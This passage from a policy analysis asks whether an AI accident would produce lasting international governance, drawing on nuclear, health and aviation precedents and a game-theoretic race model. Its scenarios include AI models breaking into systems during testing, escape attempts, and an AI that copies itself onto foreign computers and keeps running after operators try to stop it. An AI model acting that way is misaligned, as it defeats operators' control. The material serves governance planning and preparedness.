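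The explanation that best fits the record is how much each response required the major powers to give up. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions required little of them. Atomic control in 1946, inspections of biological sites and the Swiss amendment on old reactors would each have required at least one major power to give up something it valued highly, and all of them failed. Later agreements between nuclear rivals follow the same pattern. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, judge that modest bilateral agreements to give notice before missile launches have been durable and successful. They wrote this when the United States and Russia had no nuclear arms control between them for the first time since 1972.

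This reasoning risks being circular, because anyone can call a proposal expensive after a government has rejected it. The evidence is better where someone estimated the cost before the decision, as American experts did for the Swiss amendment.

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations fit the pattern worst. They required little, but the United States rejected them. A government may therefore refuse a measure that requires little because it dislikes the institution behind it. The Montreal Protocol also fits poorly, because it made large companies give up an established product. They could sell substitutes, so the final cost was low, but nobody knew in 1987 how low it would be.

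Light obligations also explain why agreements survive better than they explain how much agreements change conduct. The Montreal Protocol changed conduct more than the hotline or the test ban did, and it required more of the major producers than either of those agreements required of the superpowers.

The last candidate is an organised group that keeps pressing for change after the public has lost interest. Birkland lists advocacy groups among the conditions for policy change after a disaster, along with media attention and ideas that already exist. INPO fits well, because American nuclear companies had a lasting reason to keep one another up to standard. So does the Montreal Protocol, whose scientific panels regularly gave members new reasons to tighten the rules. The hotline fits worst, because it has run since 1963 with no movement behind it. An arrangement that places few demands on two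 governments may not need one. Persistence also has limits when the demands are high. Switzerland and its European allies pressed for years after Fukushima but secured only a declaration.

### The five conditions in the Option Space study

The Option Space proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot. Four closely match conditions tested here: an existing institution, clear attribution, harm across borders and available solutions. The record supports available solutions well, but gives weaker support to attribution and harm across borders. It suggests that existing institutions mainly make responses faster.

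The fifth condition is "political alignment", meaning that governments' incentives are close enough to overcome the usual barriers to cooperation. This is broader than low cost because it includes motives such as the Soviet Union's wish to repair its reputation after Chernobyl or American hostility to the WHO in 2025. It is also harder to test. An analyst can estimate cost before the outcome is known, but once governments have signed an agreement, it is always possible to say that their incentives were aligned.

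The Option Space does not list an organised group as a separate condition, although its account of the ozone treaty gives much of the credit to individuals. It describes George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, and Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, as policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense.

Whether SARS led to a lasting response depends on what counts as one. The Option Space treats SARS as a warning that led to no new binding treaty, because governments only revised existing regulations. But the revised regulations legally bind nearly every country, and governments have used them in every major epidemic since. If SARS counts as a success, it strengthens the case for having an agency and a set of rules in place beforehand.

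The study selected cases that were well documented, often cited in AI debates, and varied in how much cooperation followed. It includes Three Mile Island and Fukushima, so it does not look only at successes. It leaves out Bhopal and Sverdlovsk, which led to little international law for quite different reasons. It describes its conclusions as "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

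### Why thirteen events cannot settle the question

If each of the six conditions is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, but the table has only thirteen events. Several conditions also tend to occur together. Chernobyl had all six to some degree, so it cannot show which mattered most.

The events are also not independent. The three reactor accidents all involved one agency, and the three epidemics all involved another. Governments responding to a later event inherited the rules, staff and disappointments of the earlier one. Fukushima did not lead to a new warning treaty, partly because one had existed since Chernobyl.

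People also remember some of these events because agreements followed them. Adding Bhopal and Sverdlovsk reduces this bias but does not remove it, because they are famous too. Nobody can draw a fair sample of accidents that stayed hidden or obscure. Similarly, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) argues that scholars overestimate how robust international institutions are because they have concentrated on the ones that survived.

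The sample shrinks further because the warnings may not have caused some of these responses. If governments would have signed some ozone protocol in 1987 without the ozone hole, as their timetable suggests, the case is weaker evidence of what makes a warning effective. The AI incident channel is also weaker evidence if both governments mainly wanted something to announce at a summit.

### What larger samples add

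Studies with more cases avoid some of these problems, though they measure simpler things. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested in 85 countries whether worse disasters lead to better policy. It measured policy by governments' own grades of their progress in reducing disaster risk under a UN framework adopted in 2005. Governments graded themselves from 1 to 5 on each of 22 tasks in five areas, including early warning and preparedness.

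For each of the five areas, the researchers calculated the change in a country's average grade from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015, and then averaged the five changes. They compared the result with the natural hazards that struck the country in 2007–2011, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each of these figures by the country's own long-term average, so a flood that would be routine in Bangladesh could count as exceptional elsewhere.

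About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but disasters did not explain which ones. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters tended to report slightly less improvement, though the relationship was very weak. The general result held whether the researchers used the past ten years or the past forty as the baseline. Chile and Japan are both rich countries that suffered economic losses more than three times their 30-year average, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement in the sample, while Japan reported none, even after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima accident.

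The study's weak point is that officials graded their own governments. A disaster may make them judge their preparations more harshly, which would hide some real reforms. The data also include many modest disasters, since the database counts any that kills ten people or affects a hundred. Nohrstedt and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that disasters do not usually lead to reform, but weaker evidence about catastrophes as rare as Chernobyl.

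*When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?* (Squatrito, 2023) suggests the opposite. It examined how eight organisations responded to wars between 1980 and 2015 and found that the severity of the conflict was the main influence. The two results are compatible if governments react strongly to a current emergency and much less to the risk of another. An organisation can respond to a worse war by making more decisions about that war without changing its general rules, much as the US Congress did with COVID-19 in 2020.

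International organisations also change their priorities in jumps, as punctuated equilibrium predicts. *Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2017) covers the African Union, the European Union, the Organization of American States, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and the UN General Assembly from 1980 to 2015. For their 2016 working paper, Lundgren and colleagues used a computer to sort 18,523 decisions by subject and calculated how much each subject's share of the agenda changed from year to year.

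The study measured this pattern with L-kurtosis, which captures tall peaks and long tails and works better than ordinary kurtosis in small samples. A normal curve scores 0.123. Of the five bodies, the European Union scored lowest, at 0.228, and the UN General Assembly scored highest, at 0.355. National laws in Denmark, Belgium and the United States scored between 0.25 and 0.29 in earlier research. Long periods of little change and sudden jumps are therefore at least as common in international bodies as in national politics.

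Lundgren and colleagues then ranked the five organisations by how hard it is to reach a decision in them, based on voting rules, the number of members and how much members differ in things like wealth and political system. Organisations where agreement is harder had more uneven agendas, with a correlation of 0.93. With only five organisations, one unusual case could change that figure a great deal. The reasoning is plausible, though. If many different governments have to agree, pressure can build for a long time before anything changes.

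These data measure attention and are weak evidence of lasting change. Most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a jump in resolutions on a subject may be entirely symbolic. The study also did not test whether disasters caused the jumps.

### How many international organisations stay alive

International organisations survive less often than Downs expected new institutions to. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 founded between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216 had ceased to exist. Wars, depressions and other shocks were a leading immediate cause, so the kind of crisis that leads to new organisations also ends existing ones.

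Security bodies were more than twice as likely to end as those handling technical matters such as scientific standards. Organisations with few members also ended more often, although this may be because successful ones attract more members. The risk fell sharply over an organisation's first thirty years and levelled off at around fifty years. An institution that has worked for ten years is therefore less likely to end than a new one, but still more likely to end than one that has lasted thirty.

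An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*. She counted an organisation as dead if the main directory of international organisations left it out or called it inactive. She classed it as a "zombie" if it still operated but its members traded less with one another than a standard economic model predicted from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. About 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead.

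Gray argues that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and let them act without constant political control. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana. The country was relatively prosperous when CARICOM began, but Georgetown later became poor and violent, and the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. An AI agency might find recruitment even harder, since it would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts.

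Trade is a rough measure of an organisation's usefulness. The West African bloc ECOWAS achieved little on trade but developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray also notes that security organisations may lie dormant until their members need them. An emergency line between two governments would look like a zombie in most years, and the governments would find out whether it worked only in the next emergency.

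### Where the theories succeed and fail

Focusing-event theory and punctuated equilibrium best explain the timing of change. The hotline, the Chernobyl conventions and the 2005 Health Regulations were all delayed for years, then moved quickly after a shock. *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex* finds a similar pattern in forty years of energy institutions' history, with periods of stability broken by innovation.

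Neither theory is much help in predicting what governments will adopt. When Congress created the US Department of Homeland Security in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the agencies with the most influence over preventing an attack, including the FBI and the CIA, stayed outside it. Congress moved the disaster agency FEMA into the department, although the attacks had revealed no great fault in its work. Birkland attributes this partly to FEMA being less able to mobilise supporters who could keep it independent. The attacks explain why Congress reorganised the government, but they do not explain which agencies it moved. Kingdon's account is more useful for that question because an analyst using it would look at the proposals and interests that existed before the event.

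The theories also don't fully explain whether institutions survive. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that new institutions will last, but two-fifths of the international organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data did not survive. It also predicts that moderate changes will be rare, but members of the Montreal Protocol tightened it repeatedly over three decades. Birkland's definition of a focusing event concerns how people learn of a danger, so it was not meant to predict what an institution would look like twenty years later. Costs, staff and members' continuing interest are better guides to that.

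### How aviation security built up before September 2001

An event that changes little at the time can still affect the response to a later one, as happened in American aviation security. In 1985 hijackers seized TWA flight 847 after it left Athens. Jane Garvey, who headed the Federal Aviation Administration in 2001, later told the commission on the September 11 attacks that the hijacking was a watershed, after which the government put new emphasis on armed air marshals, mainly on flights abroad.

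In 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A presidential commission reported in 1990 that the security system was "seriously flawed". *Airline Insecurity* (Yeoman, 2002) says the commission recommended dozens of measures, including better training for the staff who screened passengers and FBI checks on airport workers. The commission also wanted a way to stop a bomber from checking in a suitcase and then not boarding. Relatives of the victims campaigned for reform, and Congress passed a security law in 1990, but many of the weaknesses remained.

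TWA flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. It became the year's biggest news story, although far more Americans died on the roads. Many people suspected a bomb, and a second commission, led by Vice President Al Gore, returned to several of the earlier proposals against terrorism. Investigators eventually concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, but the suspicion of an attack had helped keep those proposals in circulation.

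After September 11, Congress took less than ten weeks to pass a law that created a federal security agency, made it responsible for screening passengers, and required all checked bags to be screened. The political scientists Roger Cobb and David Primo wrote in *The Plane Truth* that many of the changes were unprecedented in scope and speed, but that "none of the issues was new to the political agenda". Earlier events had given officials a set of measures they already understood.

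Some of those measures suited the earlier attacks better than the new one. In January 2002 American airlines began matching bags to passengers on domestic flights as one way to meet the new requirement. This could have stopped a bomber who stayed on the ground, as at Lockerbie, but the September 11 hijackers boarded their planes. The September 11 attacks prompted a rule whose content had largely been shaped by Lockerbie, thirteen years earlier.

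The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, adopted security standards in the 1970s after a wave of hijackings. In 2002 it began auditing whether states followed them. Here too, a later crisis strengthened rules that an existing agency had kept in place.

Repeated events do not automatically build up like this. Nohrstedt and colleagues found no link between how often disasters struck a country and how much its policy improved. One explanation in the wider literature is that governments that are always rebuilding have little time or money left for prevention. In aviation, commissions wrote down what should change, and victims' relatives and officials remembered it. Even so, the United States left known weaknesses in place for more than a decade and acted only after attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people.

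## What different kinds of AI accident would probably lead to

The next serious AI accident may be very different from the break-ins of 2026. The five possible accidents below differ widely on the six conditions that might explain why earlier responses lasted. Only the first resembles something that has already happened, so most of the entries are judgements.

| Accident | Harm across borders | Clear attribution | Existing agency | Ready proposal | Little sacrifice by major powers | Organised group |
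|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained intrusion by a model under test | Slight | Yes, if the developer comes forward | Only in the EU | Yes, reporting duties | Yes | Partly |
| Week-long power failure in several countries | Yes | Probably, after months | For electricity, not for AI | Partly | Yes for warnings, no for limits on models | Yes, grid operators |
| Disease outbreak with disputed AI help | Yes | No | The WHO, without the United States | Partly | Yes for some health measures | Yes, in public health |
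| US–China military near miss | Both countries at risk | Only if both governments share what they know | No | Yes, better communication | Yes for communication, no for limits on weapons | Weak |
| Loss of control that a government conceals | Unknown | No | No | Partly | No | Weak |

### Another contained intrusion

Another break-in by a model under test would probably lead to a company announcement, a short pause, some changes to testing and more bills in national legislatures. A treaty would be very unlikely, because the harm would be small and the developer could say it had found and fixed the fault. If the victim were Chinese and the developer American, the two governments could use their incident channel for the first time, if it were staffed.

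Repeated accidents could make legislators more or less likely to act. They might respond to a fifth case after ignoring the first four, or they might get used to such news. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to advanced AI development, argues for the second outcome. It predicts that an AI's next attempt to escape will not be news, and that a more competent attempt after that will seem familiar.

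The response would be more likely to last if a law required companies to report incidents involving unreleased models. An industry inspectorate like INPO could also last if every developer suffered for one developer's accident. A treaty is very unlikely, because the incidents of 2026 were so similar. Whether the US Congress would pass a law is much less certain.

### A power failure in several countries

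Suppose an AI agent that manages electricity flows disconnects large parts of a grid, and several countries lose power for a week. People would die, and the harm would be obvious, but people might well doubt that AI had caused it. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which lasted less than a day, an expert panel took more than five months to publish its factual report. After Chernobyl, governments wrote and adopted both conventions within the same length of time. Until investigators reported on the AI agent's role, people could blame the weather, a bad software update or a foreign attack.

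If an AI accident cut off electricity for a week, governments would probably regulate the grid first. In 2021 a ransomware attack closed the Colonial Pipeline and left many filling stations in the south-eastern United States without fuel. Within three weeks the US government ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents. A week-long blackout would put more pressure on governments than that fuel shortage did, and the European Union could respond by restricting the use of AI in grid control rooms.

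An agreement to warn and assist other countries is also plausible, because it would require little of governments and the 1986 nuclear conventions offer a model. Of the five accidents, this one is the most likely to lead to a new treaty among many countries, though the treaty would probably not limit which models companies may build. If a hostile state had used AI to cause the failure, people would direct most of their anger at that state, and sanctions and defence spending would be more likely than rules on AI.

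Rules would last longer if governments assigned them to the bodies that already coordinate electricity across borders, since these have staff and need to talk every day. Confidence is moderate that new grid rules would follow and low that a treaty would. It would be even lower if neither the United States nor China had lost electricity.

### An outbreak in which AI help is disputed

After an outbreak of this kind, investigators would have to determine whether somebody made or altered the pathogen, and whether AI gave them help they could not have got elsewhere. A developer could search its records for suspicious conversations, but it might have deleted them or prefer not to look. If the culprit had run an openly available model on a private computer, the developer would have no records to search. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and they would have even less evidence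 for judging the role of AI.

Governments would therefore respond mainly to the disease, with vaccines, surveillance and travel restrictions. Some might require AI developers to block dangerous biological requests. Others might spend more on AI, since companies could argue that the world needed better models to defend against the next outbreak. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point, and adds that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research worldwide. Few scientists do such research, so a ban would have caused little disruption. This counts against the view that governments are likely to agree on measures that cause little disruption, and it suggests that a dispute over the cause can block even those measures.

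The measures most likely to last would be those worth having whatever the cause turned out to be, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A legal duty to keep AI records for a fixed period would also make the next dispute easier to settle. We are fairly confident that no AI treaty would follow, though our evidence comes largely from one pandemic. A confession backed by clear records could change the outcome.

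### A military near miss between the United States and China

Suppose an AI system tells Chinese commanders that an American exercise is the start of an attack, and an officer stops the response with minutes to spare. If both governments learned what had happened, they would probably make a narrow agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963. It might include a better emergency line, notice of exercises and a firmer version of their statement that humans should take part in military decisions.

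The recent record is less encouraging than that of 1963. In August 2022 China suspended several military contacts with the United States after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023. A government whose own system had failed might also say nothing, and the other government might then never learn of the near miss.

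A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions would be hard to check. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends keeping meaningful human control over these decisions but warns that international commitments are difficult to verify. Inspectors would have to examine military software that neither country would want to show them.

A hotline is more likely to work in a crisis if officials also use it in quiet times. Permanent staff, regular test messages and people who already know each other would help. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one such group, in which experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council discussed nuclear risks from 2022 to 2024. Confidence that a narrow agreement would follow is moderate if both governments acknowledge the near miss, and low if only one does. It is very unlikely that either would give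 up useful military AI.

### A loss of control that one government conceals

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. If this happened in a secret government laboratory and staff contained it after a few weeks, the most likely outcome would be no international response. The government would tighten its procedures and classify the report. News might come out only years later, as it did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

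A government would find it harder to keep an accident secret if the AI system had copied itself onto computers abroad. Other governments would then have their own evidence, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. But they might not be able to tell whose system it was, and the government responsible could deny everything while the others lost time they needed to stop the system.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study, judged which abilities governments would need in four kinds of AI crisis, such as the power to shut down a model or to act jointly with other states. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities rated had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. Existing institutions also seemed less ready for loss of control than for biological or cyber crises. The researchers consider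 these results tentative because they had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice.

A lasting arrangement would have to make admitting a failure less damaging than hiding it. Governments could promise not to punish a state that gives prompt warning, and could protect staff who report a concealed accident. Monitoring large data centres would be more reliable, but it would reveal more than most governments want to show. We can be confident that secrecy would delay a response. Any prediction of what would follow exposure is little better than a guess, because it depends on what the system did and the historical record includes only secrets that came out.

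### How much to expect from a warning

Probably none of these accidents would lead the major powers to accept a binding limit on AI capabilities. Many people who use the term "warning shot" hope for such a limit, but they disagree about whether an accident would make it more likely.

The hopeful view is that an accident would make it easier for governments to act, because the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. A minister who restricts a profitable technology because of a prediction will be blamed for the cost and get no credit for preventing a disaster. After an accident, the same minister can point to the victims, and people can see that a safeguard has failed without having to accept a long argument about future systems. Chernobyl led governments to adopt a treaty on warning each other of nuclear accidents, which they had put off for years. But the major powers could not agree to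 give up atomic weapons even after Hiroshima had shown how dangerous they were.

A second group replies that people learn from an accident only what they are ready to learn. Those who have never heard of loss of control will see a software fault, and they may keep believing the first explanation they hear. If Anyone Builds It adds that any disaster people survive will come from a fairly weak system, so they may draw no conclusion about stronger ones. They may even decide that the system failed because it was not clever enough. The same page gives the invasion of Iraq as an example of preparation. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and they used the September 11 attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. This is good evidence that a prepared group can steer the response to a shock, which is also a reason to worry about which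 group will be best prepared.

Others think lasting international governance doesn't require an accident. Concern about AI has grown for years without a catastrophe, and job losses alone might create political pressure. Political leaders can survive most disasters that kill other people, but an uncontrolled AI could threaten them too, so they have a personal reason to act early. Governments have also made treaties without a disaster, including those on Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967, though in those treaties states gave up things they could not yet do or did not badly want. Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging precedent, because several governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one and responded by trying to build it.

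The most pessimistic view is that an accident could speed up the race to build more advanced AI. A frightening accident also shows how powerful the technology is. A government that learned of one might conclude that it could not let a rival win that race, especially a rival it considered careless.

### A race that a larger disaster does not slow

David Tan, a finance researcher, has put part of this argument into mathematics. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two countries racing to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. The one that launches first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

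- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Here *V* is the value of a safe AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, and *S* is the share of the value that goes to the follower. *D* is what a disaster would cost each country, and *I* is the leader's investment. The term for disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, because an uncontrolled AGI would harm both countries whoever had launched it. To find the advantage of going first, subtract the follower's payoff from the leader's:

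(1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*

*D* no longer appears. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100, the chance of safety is 80 per cent, the investment is 10 and the follower gets nothing. An accident then convinces both countries that each would lose 500 in a disaster, not 300.

| Outcome | Payoff before the accident (*D* = 300) | Payoff after the accident (*D* = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch first | 10 | −30 |
| Let the rival launch first | −60 | −100 |
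| Advantage of launching first | 70 | 70 |
| Neither launches | 0 | 0 |

Before the accident, a country could expect to gain a little by launching. Afterwards it expects to lose 30, but it still launches because it would lose 100 by letting its rival go first. "Suicide region" is Tan's name for the range of cases in which countries race despite an expected loss. The worse a disaster would be, the wider this range becomes.

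The accident can make things worse if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent. The advantage of launching first then rises from 130 before the accident to 170 after it. The more a country worries about disaster, the more reason it has to hurry.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will launch. The last row of the table shows what happens without that assumption. If a treaty ensured that neither launched, waiting would be worth 0. Before the accident, each country would still be tempted to cheat for a gain of 10. After the accident, cheating would mean an expected loss of 30, so neither would want to cheat as long as it believed the other was complying. In this example, the warning does change the decision, but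 only once there is a treaty that lets each side check the other's compliance.

Tan contrasts his result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research institute, in which cooperation is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. In that model countries choose before the race starts, while in Tan's they are already racing. Tan also warns that inspection could backfire near the end of the race, because a country that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system.

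A liability rule would change another assumption, that the leader pays no more for a disaster than the follower. If the leader alone had to pay an extra 350 when its system failed, the one-in-five chance of failure would cancel its advantage of 70. Tan proposes collecting a deposit in advance and keeping it if the leader launches without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. Because the leader would be certain to lose the deposit, any amount above 70 would outweigh its advantage in this example. Governments could impose such a rule on companies, but no court could easily impose it on the United States or China.

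Sharing the prize would also remove the leader's reason to hurry, but only if the follower received at least about 44 per cent of its value. Neither government seems likely to promise the other that much, or to believe such a promise.

In the model, a warning is also only news about how bad a disaster would be. An accident could also show that the technology is less reliable than people thought, which does affect the race. If both countries cut their estimate of safety from 80 to 60 per cent, the advantage of going first would fall from 70 to 50, and it would disappear only when the estimate fell to 10 per cent. Real leaders do not always behave like the players in the model. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 while its competitors carried on, perhaps because the embarrassment had fallen on OpenAI alone. Such embarrassment resembles a small private liability, and the delay was short.

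### How far AI could move during negotiations

Even governments that want an agreement need time to write one. METR, which tests what AI models can do, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months (METR, 2026).

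Dividing the length of past talks by these figures gives the number of doublings that would take place during similar talks on AI.

| Precedent | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon | Doublings at 7 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions, from accident to adoption | 5 months | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| Health Regulations after SARS | 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times | 3.4 | About 11 times |
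| Pandemic Agreement, from the start of talks to adoption | 41 months | 11.4 | About 2,700 times | 5.9 | About 58 times |

METR put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours. At the faster rate, it would reach about 70 hours after five months and more than 70,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work, after 41 months. The five-month figure is a reasonable forecast, but the 41-month figure mainly shows how little anyone can say about AI that far ahead.

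*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, which would mean between 10 and 13 doublings in 41 months. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

A more serious objection is that these tasks are tidier than real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's measure with data from inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's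 figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, performance on real work would lag the trend by about five doublings, or 18 months, and negotiators would face the same rate of change. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean practical abilities are improving more slowly than the table assumes.

AI development could also speed up. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, thinks AI has already roughly doubled the speed of some AI research, though he says a shortage of computing power might slow this down later (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

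A longer time horizon does not necessarily mean greater danger, but a treaty that took three years to negotiate would probably apply to systems very different from the one that caused the accident. A rule that named a particular level of ability could be out of date before it took effect. One way around this might be to follow the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten limits on a listed chemical without a new treaty. Doing some of the work before an accident can also shorten the talks.

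### What governments can prepare before an accident

A short draft agreement on warning and assistance would be the easiest thing to prepare. It could take much of its structure from the 1986 nuclear conventions and add provisions to address their weaknesses. An AI version could set a reporting deadline in hours, as the International Health Regulations do, and cover models that a company has not released. It could also specify which technical secrets a government may withhold, because a government that fears losing them may report nothing. Drafters should keep this agreement separate from any limits on AI development, as negotiators did with the hotline.

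People who want stronger measures can draft those as well. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if governments decide to. It would include ways to monitor and control the specialised chips that AI needs. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the ability to stop. The distinction is sensible, though a rival may not accept it. Building the switch would require inspections and shared control of chips, the kind of sacrifice that major powers have usually refused.

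The draft would have to come with definitions of an incident. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that the IAEA's standard classes of nuclear incident let different organisations interpret an event quickly, without arguing about terms in the middle of a crisis. AI incidents are harder to classify. For example, a model might copy part of itself out of a company's systems and then be unable to do more, and experts could disagree about how serious that was.

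It would be easier to begin with observable events. Governments could agree to report any case in which a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, or keeps running after its operators have tried to stop it. Some experimental evidence supports avoiding vaguer thresholds. Mengesha cites games about climate change in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it and understood the stakes.

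Response plans set out who does what once an event meets the definition. Some AI companies already have "if-then commitments" to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that people can agree on these without agreeing on whether the danger is near. But companies mostly write them for themselves, and a crisis would also involve cloud providers, power companies and several parts of government.

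Mengesha therefore proposes a registry in which each organisation would file a dated plan for a set of scenarios written by an independent panel. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. To discourage empty promises, organisations could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Companies would probably resist, since a detailed plan limits their freedom and costs money, while most of the benefit goes to others. Governments would be even less willing to show their plans to rivals, but they could exchange a few basic facts, such as which office has the authority to shut down a data centre.

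Governments have reason to start with plans for working together. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies tested. These steps were useful in many scenarios but seldom decisive. When the researchers counted only measures that could stop a crisis, the ability to restrict a model's deployment ranked first. A government that prepared only meetings and contact lists would therefore lack the legal power to restrict deployment, which it might need most.

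Finally, somebody has to be able to work out what happened. Swedish laboratories traced the Chernobyl fallout. The equivalent for AI would be a small technical team, perhaps drawn from several national AI safety institutes, with the right to receive a developer's logs and the skill to read them. The rules would have to require companies to keep those logs. China and the United States may not trust a joint team at first, but each could name its own investigators, and the two countries could agree on what evidence to exchange.

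The two governments could test much of this without waiting for an accident. One could send the other a message about an invented break-in, and both could time how long the right official took to read it, understand it and reply.
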